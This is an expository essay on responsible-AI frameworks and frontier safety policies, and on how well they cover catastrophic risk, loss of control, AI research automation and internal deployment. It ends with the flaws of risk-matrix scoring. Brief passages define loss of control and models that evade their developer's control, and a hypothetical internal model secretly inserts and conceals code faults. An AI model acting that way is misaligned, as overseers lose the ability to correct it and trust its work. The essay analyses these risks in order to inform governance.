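# Responsible-AI frameworks and the risks of catastrophic or self-improving AI

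## What responsible-AI frameworks are and which risks are in question

A responsible-AI framework is a set of principles, processes or controls that an organisation follows in order to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) acceptably. Governments, standards bodies and companies began to write these frameworks in the late 2010s, mostly in response to existing harms, such as recruitment software that marked women down, face recognition that failed on darker skin, and decisions that nobody could explain to the people they affected. The frameworks therefore deal mostly with fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and accountability. Over the same period, people have also come to worry that the most capable AI systems might help someone make a biological weapon, escape the control of the people who run them, or take over the work of building their own successors. It is unclear whether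 a method for finding bias in hiring software can address any of these risks, but it might, since the method is more general than the problems that prompted it.

### From principles to procedures

The first responsible-AI frameworks were statements of principle. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI based on human rights, fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, which covers similar ground but gives more attention to culture, education and the environment. Neither is legally binding. *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) cites a count of more than 160 sets of ethical principles from governments, industry bodies and universities, and describes a persistent gap between principle and practice. An engineer who reads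 that AI should be fair, for example, still does not know how to measure fairness or what to do if the result is poor.

Technical standards partly fill that gap. In 2023, ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management in any kind of organisation, into guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned roles, internal audits and corrections an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. Large companies also have their own standards. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, for example, requires product teams to carry out an impact assessment on the systems they build.

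The central document in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Congress directed NIST to produce a risk framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after public comment, several drafts and multiple workshops, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework is voluntary and applies to any sector and any type of AI. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD, and its definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, partly from ISO 31000. The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it does its intended job dependably; it does not endanger people, property or the environment; it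 withstands attacks and mishaps; someone is accountable for it, and the people who deal with it can get information about it; its users can learn how it works and why it gave a particular output; it protects privacy; and it treats people fairly, which includes keeping harmful bias in check.

The working part of the framework consists of four functions. In Govern, an organisation puts people, policies and lines of responsibility in place. In Map, it establishes what the system is for, where it will run and whom it could hurt. In Measure, it tests the system for the risks identified in Map. In Manage, it decides what to do about the results. The four functions contain 72 short statements of outcomes, such as "Fairness and bias [...] are evaluated and results are documented". An organisation may pick the statements that suit its needs and resources rather than treat them as a checklist.

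NIST is now revising the framework. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) on its website, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 has a category on workforce diversity, so at least that part will change. The notice does not mention the four functions.

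### One hiring tool, four functions

Responsible-AI frameworks are easiest to understand through the kind of problem they were built for. A hypothetical retailer, for example, receives tens of thousands of job applications a year and wants software to rank them. The software would learn from the retailer's past hiring decisions, so if managers used to favour men, it would too. Jafari and colleagues cite a real case, Amazon's recruitment system, which systematically discriminated against female candidates.

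Govern comes before anyone builds anything. The retailer's executives take responsibility for decisions about the tool's risks. Its lawyers write down which discrimination laws apply. The company also decides how much risk it will accept, and here it requires the tool to shortlist women at a rate at least four-fifths of the rate for men. US enforcement agencies have used that ratio since 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting hiring practices that may discriminate. NIST leaves both the metric and the threshold to human judgement.

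Next the retailer maps the use. It records the tool's purpose (ranking applications for shop-floor jobs), its users (recruiters, who see the ranking and make the final choice), the people it affects and the limits of what it can infer from a CV. Then it estimates how likely and how large each possible harm is, based on past uses of similar systems and public incident reports, including the Amazon case. After this step, the company should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

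To measure bias, the analysts run the tool on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women with comparable qualifications. It shortlists 300 of the men (30%) and 180 of the women (18%). The ratio of these rates is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6, well below the minimum of 0.8. As the framework recommends, the assessment includes people who did not build the tool. They trace much of the gap to the weight the model gives to an unbroken employment record, which penalises career breaks for childcare.

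Under Manage, the retailer can mitigate a risk, transfer it to someone else, avoid it or accept it. It chooses to mitigate, so it retrains the model without the offending feature and repeats the test. Now 270 women make the shortlist and the ratio is 0.9. The test file held too few disabled applicants to assess how the tool treats them, so the retailer documents this as a residual risk. It then puts the tool into use with a monthly check on the ratio, a way for rejected applicants to appeal, and a named manager authorized to switch the tool off. If the ratio slips to 0.7 in the sixth month, the manager switches the tool off and the retailer starts the process again.

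The procedure works well here, largely because the problem is easy to manage. The tool does one job in one place. The harm is a difference between two rates, which anyone with the records can calculate. A mistake hurts people, but the company can discover it within weeks, correct it and invite back the applicants it wrongly rejected, and recruiters can return to reading applications by hand the same afternoon. The result also depends heavily on the retailer's honesty. A less scrupulous firm could have set a laxer ratio or skipped the monthly check, and NIST would not have stopped it. NIST also cautions that a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be unfair, for instance if people with disabilities can't use it.

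### Frontier safety frameworks

Since 2023, companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have published a separate kind of document, the frontier safety framework, which sets out a developer's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its own models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the first four, published by Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and a smaller company, Magic, in July 2024. Another 13 companies had by then promised to follow. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a framework, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

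These frameworks usually cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own in ways their developers cannot control. Alaga and colleagues find four components in a typical framework. The developer sets out how its systems could lead to catastrophe, says how it will gather evidence of dangerous abilities, specifies the safeguards that each level of ability calls for, and explains how it will hold itself to these commitments. They note that ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 have the same four components. The components also closely match Map, Measure, Manage and Govern, so the two families of frameworks have a similar structure. A weakness of both is that no universal standard exists for an acceptable level of risk, so each developer sets its own, much as the retailer did.

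The retailer studied one use of its tool, but a frontier developer has to ask what a model could do in anyone's hands, including uses the developer forbids. The retailer also acted because it had measured a harm, whereas several AI companies have acted before anyone had been hurt or anyone had shown that someone would be. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

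Researchers have divided the risks in a similar way. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as more extreme dangers. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. They sort the remaining risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

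### Four terms

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass death or damage on a comparable scale. Authors differ widely on how much damage counts as catastrophic.

Systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads across a society, a market or an infrastructure. The term refers to how the harm spreads, so a systemic harm need not kill anyone. Bengio and colleagues use it for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which can occur without any single faulty system causing them. The European Union's AI Act defines the term more narrowly, roughly as large-scale risks that come specifically from the most capable general-purpose models.

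Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In an ordinary malfunction, the operator still has control. For example, a hiring tool that misranks applicants stays where its operator deployed it, and the operator can switch it off.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same with less and less human work. It differs from AI research automation, which is the share of AI research and development that AI systems carry out. That share could rise a long way without speeding up progress if the remaining human work limited the pace. Bengio and colleagues count a dramatic acceleration among the plausible paths for AI progress to 2030, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Though not a harm in itself, recursive self-improvement could bring dangerous abilities sooner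 than the people responsible for safeguards expect.

### Where catastrophe begins

Alaga and colleagues call a risk catastrophic if it can result in at least 10,000 deaths or at least 100 billion dollars in economic costs to society, though they say the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a death threshold a hundred times higher. In that study, 272 experts rated risks anonymously over three rounds. The highest severity grade meant more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

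California sets a much lower threshold in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. The threshold is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the full definition in *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025). An earlier draft set the casualty figure at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.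 The risk must be foreseeable and material, and risks from information that is already public in much the same form do not count.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a fourth threshold, an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The survey's term for this is a major harm event, not a catastrophe, but the threshold is still useful for comparison. Four invented cases show which events each threshold includes.

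| Case | Alaga and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues | SB 53 | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model, acting without oversight, attacks a hospital network: 200 deaths, $3 billion of damage | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists release a toxin with expert-level help from a frontier model: 20,000 deaths, $40 billion of damage | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI trading systems at many firms all sell at once: no deaths, $300 billion lost | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
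| AI-made falsehoods end free elections in most of the world: no deaths or losses that anyone can count | No | Yes | No | No |

No two columns agree, and the lowest thresholds do not give the broadest coverage. SB 53 covers the hospital attack, which both research definitions exclude. It does not cover the market crash, which costs a hundred times as much, because the crash fits none of the three listed kinds of conduct. Self-improvement alone meets none of these definitions, so a developer whose models had begun to design their successors would have nothing to report under them until some further harm was in prospect.

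The thresholds also imply a monetary value for each death. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold gives 10 million dollars per death for Alaga and colleagues, which is near the value US regulators use when they weigh the cost of safety rules, and 100,000 dollars for Saeri and colleagues. On the Saeri scale, a risk can therefore reach the top grade far more easily through financial loss than through deaths. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than 100 billion dollars of damage. This matters for the study's best-known result, that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as now. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed pragmatic countermeasures. One of the five was environmental harm and another was inequality and unemployment, and for both, a loss of 100 billion dollars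 is much easier to picture than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that the experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, that the anchors may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10% mark.

Probabilities from different surveys are hard to compare for the same reason. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 31% by 2035, for harm from AI of any kind. The panel of Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5% chance by 2030 for harm from dangerous capabilities alone, with a death toll 20,000 times as high. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the panels were different people and the second scale also includes slow and intangible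 harms. But a reader who saw only the percentages would probably be wrong to treat the higher one as the more serious warning.

How a framework defines "catastrophic" affects when a company following it would stop development. NIST advises that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until someone can manage the risks sufficiently. It sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic", so a company that sets the threshold at fifty deaths and one that sets it at a million would both be following the advice, but would stop at very different points.

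### A test of coverage

It is therefore not much use to ask whether a framework covers catastrophic risk in general. Nearly any of them can claim to, because the definition of risk as probability combined with consequences has no upper end. The claim becomes testable when somebody names one particular risk, states the line at which it counts, and puts four questions about the people who apply the framework:

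1. Would they have to bring this risk into view, by writing it down as something that could happen?
2. Would they have to measure it, by a method that someone else could repeat?
3. Would they have to set a limit before they saw the result?
4. Would something definite happen, at the hands of someone with the power to do it, once the result passed the limit?

The retailer passes on all four questions. Its mapping identified discrimination as a risk, it measured a ratio of 0.6 against a limit of 0.8, and it retrained the model and gave a manager the authority to switch it off. Arguably it passed only because it chose to, which is why the questions include the words "have to". Under a voluntary framework, it is often the case that a careful organisation would take such steps but a careless one need not. The questions also depend on one another. A limit is useless if nobody can measure the quantity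 it refers to, and without a limit, whoever is in charge on the day decides how to respond to a measurement. NIST's advice on catastrophic risk, for instance, does well on the fourth question because stopping is a definite response, but badly on the third because the same document prescribes no risk tolerance and so doesn't specify when to stop.

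## Which risks and which systems the frameworks cover

Most research on coverage has dealt with the first of those four questions, whether a document mentions a risk at all. Researchers take a large set of laws, policies or standards and record which risks each one mentions. These counts are useful, but a framework can mention a risk without providing a safeguard against it, or without applying to the systems that pose it.

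### What US federal documents mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scored 684 US federal documents from the AGORA archive against a list of 24 AI risks. The documents date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and include executive orders, agency guidance, enacted laws and proposed bills. For each risk, a document scored one if it did not mention the risk, two if it mentioned the risk in no more than a few sentences without any specific measure, and three, or "good coverage", if it set out explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

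| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 23.8% | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI with goals that conflict with human goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

As the middle of this table shows, more documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination. National security probably explains part of this, since it comes up in 415 of the documents, more than any other sector.

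However, this comparison depends on how the list divides risks. The list splits bias into two risks, and 84 documents mention the other one, unequal performance across groups. Depending on the overlap, between 87 and 171 documents mention at least one of the two. "Dangerous capabilities" is a single broad category that covers deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons development, cyber-offence, AI development and the ability of a system to spread itself. AI that builds AI falls under this category, but the count doesn't show how many of the 123 documents mention it.

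Far fewer documents address a risk in detail than mention it. Only 40 documents, or 6% of the total, set out measures against dangerous capabilities, and ten do so for AI with conflicting goals, the category closest to loss of control. The same is true of familiar risks. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems are mentioned in 332 documents, the most for any risk, but only 73 treat them in detail. The scale does not grade whether a document sets limits, so a document could get the top score of three by describing a thorough testing procedure without saying what result would be unacceptable.

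These figures have several limitations. They describe federal laws and policy, not responsible-AI frameworks, and a company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 without reading any of the 684 documents. Hung and colleagues also give every document equal weight, so a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order. AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For instance, developing a biological weapon has been a federal crime since 1990, whether or not AI is involved, but a count of AI documents won't reflect that. A low count may therefore mean that older law already covers the risk.

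The scoring is another weakness. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score the documents, after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents. The group found that when a document contained a lot of language about governance, the model tended to credit it with coverage it did not have. The true counts are therefore probably lower, though not necessarily by the same proportion for each risk.

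The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, which MIT researchers built by combining 74 existing classifications of AI risk. The first version, published in 2024, had 23 risk types, and the average document it drew on named 34% of them, or about eight. That figure describes how much risk taxonomies cover, so it is not a failure rate for frameworks. A taxonomy of privacy risks doesn't need to list the other 22 types, and leaving them out makes nobody less safe.

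### How the frameworks compare

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) compare frameworks more directly in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. All three work at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and they sort risks by what an auditor can test. They checked 18 frameworks against eight of their own categories and recorded a close match, a weaker match or none.

The OECD principles, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 all closely match the categories for bias, privacy, reliability, governance and transparency. NIST and ISO also match closely on security and misuse, while the OECD principles match less closely. Only the OECD principles match on environmental impact. The clearest gap is in agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out chains of actions with less human involvement. NIST has a weaker match in this category, and the OECD and ISO have none. Galdon Clavell and colleagues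 attribute this to timing, because a standard takes years to negotiate and agents came into use within about eighteen months.

The crosswalk is less informative about extreme risks, because none of its eight categories is specifically for catastrophic risk. Help with weapons would fall under security and misuse, but a framework needs to match only one subcategory to be rated a close match, so ordinary cybersecurity provisions would be enough. Loss of meaningful human control belongs to a category that Eticas has not yet published. At least one blank also looks doubtful, because the crosswalk shows no match between agentic AI and the AI Risk Repository, although the repository has a category for multi-agent risks. Eticas also sells audits, which gives it some interest in finding that frameworks leave a lot for auditors to do.

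The same work shows how much is involved in going from naming a risk to measuring it. Seven of the 18 frameworks include something that corresponds to leaks of personal data. To measure this risk, Galdon Clavell and colleagues used published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The testers had placed email addresses in the model's input text and then tried to make the model reveal them. It never did when they simply asked. After they showed it one example of a model disclosing an address, it revealed them in 51% of trials, and after three examples in 84%. On the Eticas scale, any rate of 60% or more gets the worst severity grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest mark.

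Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide the fact that the protection breaks down under light pressure. The auditors had to choose the test, the measure and the cut-off themselves, because naming a risk doesn't specify any of them. Eticas has run this process only for privacy and bias, and it publishes the cut-offs only for this example. If a framework named biological weapons as a risk, someone would still have to do the equivalent work.

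### Which risks experts consider catastrophic

Document counts don't measure which risks deserve attention. The expert study by Saeri and colleagues is a natural comparison because it uses the same 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for transparency.

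For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five grades of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues did not specify those efforts further, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

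Eighteen risks reached at least 10% without new measures. They include the seven in the table below, as well as governance failure at about 14% and false information at 12.8%. The table shows the experts' averages next to the counts from Hung and colleagues. Its first five rows are the risks that stayed above 10% even with pragmatic measures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures | Federal documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
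|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 21 | 1 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% | 36 | 7 |
| AI with goals that conflict with human goals | About 17% | 9% | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 251 | 41 |

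The risk of weapons and cyberattacks has two possible counts because Hung and colleagues appear to have swapped its definition with that of fraud in their appendix. Both counts are well above the 87 for discrimination.

Two of the five most stubborn risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons, get a fair amount of federal attention. The other three get very little, and only one document has detailed measures against the concentration of power. This evidence suggests that slow economic and environmental harms are the most neglected, at least in federal policy. AI with conflicting goals is also badly neglected. It is about as likely to cause a catastrophe as competitive dynamics but gets less than a sixth as many mentions.

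The percentages are averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it reflects only the variation among these experts, not the possibility that all of them are too worried. Some of the experts had nominated themselves for the panel. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though that was for an event that kills 800 million people. The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, but it still depends on the severity scale.

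The number of documents about a risk also should not have to rise in line with its probability, because a single enforceable law could reduce the risk more than a hundred strategy papers. These counts omit California's SB 53, which binds the developers of the most capable models, because it is a state law.

### Four extreme risks in three frameworks

The next table covers four of the risks at issue here and three leading frameworks: the OECD's Recommendation as amended in May 2024, version 1.0 of the NIST framework, and ISO/IEC 42001. Each cell shows whether the text names the risk, has a procedure for it, and sets a limit with a consequence.

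| Risk | OECD principles | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Not named. General safeguards against misuse. No limit. | Not named. General steps to map, measure and manage harm. The organisation sets its own limit. | Not named. Impact assessment includes foreseeable misuse. The organisation sets its own limit. |
| Loss of control | Not named. Systems should have a means of override, repair or safe shutdown. No limit. | Not named. Someone should have responsibility for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use. The organisation sets its own limit. | Not named. An annex lists the level of automation as a source of risk. The organisation sets its own limit. |
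| AI research automation | Not named. No specific procedure. No limit. | Not named. No specific procedure. No specific limit. | Not named. No specific procedure. No specific limit. |
| Multi-agent failure | Not named. No specific procedure. No limit. | Not named, though harm to "interrelated systems" is in a list of harms. No specific procedure or limit. | Not named. No specific procedure. No specific limit. |

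None of the twelve cells contains a risk by name. The same exercise for discrimination would come out very differently. The OECD principles and the NIST framework both name fairness, as the previous section showed, and ISO/IEC 42001 lists it among the objectives an organisation may adopt. (NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement from July 2024, does name chemical and biological weapons.)

All three texts are deliberately general, and a general text can cover a risk it doesn't name. NIST states that a system's remaining safety risk should not exceed the organisation's tolerance. If a developer identified help with biological weapons as a risk, found a way to measure it and set a tolerance, it would have everything the test of coverage requires, including NIST's advice to stop where catastrophic risks are present. ISO/IEC 42001 goes further, because an organisation that wants a certificate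 must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks.

All of this depends on the developer identifying the risk, and nothing in the three texts would make it do so. A developer that never listed biological weapons as a risk could complete every later step without breaking a rule. A certificate might not expose the omission either because, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues note, ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation's management processes, not the measured behaviour of its AI systems. An auditor would check that the developer had assessed its risks and acted on the results, and the developer might well pass despite the omission.

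### The intended-use problem

A developer could easily miss such a risk, because assessments under these frameworks usually begin with the system's intended purpose. The first statement under NIST's Map function covers a system's intended purposes and the settings in which people will use it, and under a later one the organisation specifies its target application. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation considers the intended purpose of its AI systems when it sets up its management system, and one of the standard's controls is meant to ensure that people use each system as intended.

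Auditors work in much the same way. For software that screens CVs, Galdon Clavell and colleagues would examine bias, privacy, governance and transparency, adding reliability, security and agentic AI for a self-driving car. This method saves a great deal of effort. For example, the retailer mentioned earlier was right not to test whether its hiring tool could help design a toxin.

The method fails for a general-purpose model, which has no single use. A developer might sell access to one model to 5,000 organisations that all follow NIST's framework conscientiously. A law firm assesses the risks of drafting contracts with it, a hospital the risks of summarising patients' notes, and the retailer the risks of ranking job applications. None of them lists biological weapons as a risk, because none plans to make them. Every assessment may be correct, but someone who wants to make such a weapon can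 open an ordinary account without submitting an assessment.

The danger in this case comes from what the model can do, so the developer would have to assess the model itself. Another assessment by a customer would not help. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel took a similar view. On nearly all 24 risks, its median rating of developers' responsibility was four or five out of five, while its ratings for users and the public were moderate at most. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, action by the organisations that deploy a model "would come too late or operate at too small a scale".

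The frameworks' references to misuse cover catastrophic risks only in part. The OECD principles cover intentional misuse, and the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers foreseeable misuse. A diligent developer would include weapons under foreseeable misuse, but the developer decides what is foreseeable, and the less it knows about biology, the less it will foresee. Misuse also implies a person who misuses the system, so the term doesn't cover a model that evades its operator's instructions while doing a legitimate task. NIST's provision for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use does apply to that case, but only after someone has noticed the departure.

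### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also use a model internally for months without selling it, for example to write code, run experiments or help train the next model. None of the three frameworks excludes this internal deployment. NIST wrote its framework for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 is for those that develop, provide or use them. The definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* are equally broad, and count an organisation that uses AI internally as a deployer.

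The gap is in how the procedures work. The retailer relied on applicants who could appeal and on a public record of what had gone wrong with similar tools. A model that only its developer uses may have no outside users to consult, no customers to complain and no public incidents to learn from. People outside the company could still suffer if the model escaped its controls or passed a hidden flaw on to its successor. Because no product connects them to the model, the usual search for affected groups would probably miss them.

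Safety tests may also come too late, because NIST's statements on reliability and safety are about the system "to be deployed", and a company may not count its own researchers' use of a model as deployment. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and plans to release it in June. From January, 200 engineers use it to write training code for the next model, and it can start jobs on the company's computers without human approval. The developer runs its safety tests in May, as its release procedure requires. If the tests show that the model sometimes inserts faults into code and conceals them, the developer has four months of code to search, some of which has already been used to train the next model. Testing the model in January, before the engineers started using it, would have avoided this.

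ISO/IEC 42001 allows another gap in coverage because an organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system. A developer could include its customer services, exclude its research systems and still hold a valid certificate. The certificate would state its scope, but a customer who saw only the logo would not know that the research systems were excluded. Laws have begun to cover internal use, and SB 53 requires reporting on it.

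### Scope by capability and autonomy

The alternative is to base a framework's scope on what a model can do and how freely it can act, wherever people use it. Frontier safety frameworks already partly do this, because they start from dangerous abilities instead of a product's purpose. A responsible-AI framework could start there too and keep its existing assessments of particular uses.

In practice, the developer would keep a list of all the models it has trained, including those it does not plan to release. It would test each one against a fixed list of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It would also record each model's autonomy: which tools and computers it can reach, how long it works before a person checks the results, and whether it can change its own permissions or the code that trains its successor. A model that exceeded a stated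 level of capability or autonomy would need a full assessment before anyone, including the developer's own staff, used it. The developer would repeat the assessment whenever the model gained a new ability or permission.

Capability and autonomy both matter because the same model can be far more dangerous in one setting than in another. In a chat window, an employee reads each answer before acting on it. If the same model is allowed to start training runs overnight, it can do damage before anyone wakes up. A much weaker system with wide permissions can also be harmful. In the January example, the developer might let its engineers use the model immediately for code they check line by line, but withhold permission to start jobs until the tests were complete.

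The developer would assess the underlying model once, and the retailer would assess how it uses that model, so the retailer would not have to test its hiring tool for knowledge of toxins. But the retailer would need to know what the developer had found and whether any changes of its own, such as further training or access to new tools, had made the developer's assessment out of date.

A more serious objection is that good tests of dangerous capabilities take time and specialist staff, and a developer may produce many versions of a model in a year. One quick filter is the amount of computing power used in training. SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer can calculate that total without testing the model. But a smaller model may acquire dangerous abilities through better training methods or access to tools, while some large models will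 turn out to be harmless. Computing power is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which models to test first, but not for skipping tests altogether.

Even a well-designed scope of this kind would miss some of the risks that worried the experts most. Of the five that stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures, it would cover dangerous capabilities as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Environmental harm, inequality and the concentration of power depend less on what any single model can do than on how many companies build and use AI and who profits from it. Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards on models cannot resolve such problems and look instead to competition policy and labour protections. Multi-agent failure would be only partly covered, because each agent might look harmless when its developer assesses it alone.

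## How risk is scored and how much is accepted

After an organisation lists a risk, it has to decide how large the risk is and whether to accept it. It usually multiplies the severity of the harm by its likelihood and compares the result with a limit. When a harm is rare and enormous, this method can rank risks in the wrong order, and whether the risk is accepted depends heavily on who chose the limit.

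### The five-by-five matrix

Organisations seldom know the exact probability of a hazard, so they often sort hazards into rough bands. One common technique, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, is a matrix of consequences and likelihoods. In the five-by-five version, staff grade each hazard from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, then multiply the grades to get a score of up to 25. An invented company might use these bands:

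| Grade | Likelihood in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $500,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $500,000 to $5 million |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | $5 million to $50 million |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $50 million to $500 million |
| 5 | 50% or more | $500 million or more |

Suppose Hazard A is a serious outage of the company's main service, with a 50% chance of happening in any year and a cost of $10 million. Its inherent risk, the score before any safeguards, is 5 x 3 = 15. The company then buys backup servers, which cut the chance to 10%. The residual risk, the score with this safeguard in place, is 3 x 3 = 9. If company policy is to accept any score below 10, the work on Hazard A is finished.

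The company chose the 10, since neither NIST nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a level. Ziosi and colleagues describe two ways to choose one, both from IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques. One is to base it on risk-bearing capacity, meaning how much risk the organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. The other is to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under ALARP, a firm keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes.

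### Two hazards in the wrong order

Hazard B has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a loss of $100 billion. It gets the lowest grade for likelihood and the highest for severity, so it scores 1 x 5 = 5, a third of Hazard A's original 15. Under the company's policy, managers would have to act on the outage but could accept Hazard B without doing anything.

Expected loss, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, gives the opposite order. For Hazard A it is 50% of $10 million, or $5 million a year. For Hazard B it is 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million a year, which is 20 times as much.

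The most obvious fault is that the top severity band has no upper limit, so losses of $500 million and $100 billion both get a 5. Adding more bands would not be enough, because even with two more of the same width, Hazard B would get a 7 for severity and a score of 7, still less than half of Hazard A's. The deeper fault is in the multiplication, since each step up in severity stands for ten times as much money but a move from 4 to 5 raises the score by only a quarter.

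One fix is to write both quantities as powers of ten and add the exponents, which is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Hazard A then scores about -0.3 + 7 = 6.7 and Hazard B scores -3 + 11 = 8, so B correctly ranks higher.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000 warns that numerical scores can mislead. They also cite research on how scores hide uncertainty, particularly when people compare risks from different fields or decide where to spend money, which are both things companies use a matrix for. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which tells developers how they can comply with parts of the AI Act, still accepts a score or a matrix as an estimate of systemic risk. One of its examples rates the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high". The code also lets developers use probability distributions, which are a better option.

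### What expected loss leaves out

A company can calculate expected loss correctly and still prioritize the wrong hazard, because most of the loss may fall on other people. If the company is worth $2 billion, its owners can lose at most $2 billion of the $100 billion at stake in Hazard B. Their expected loss from Hazard B is 0.1% of $2 billion, or $2 million a year, which is less than the $5 million from Hazard A. A manager who deals with the outage first may therefore be serving the shareholders well. The other $98 billion falls on people outside the firm, and a risk tolerance based on how much the firm can bear would leave out that loss.

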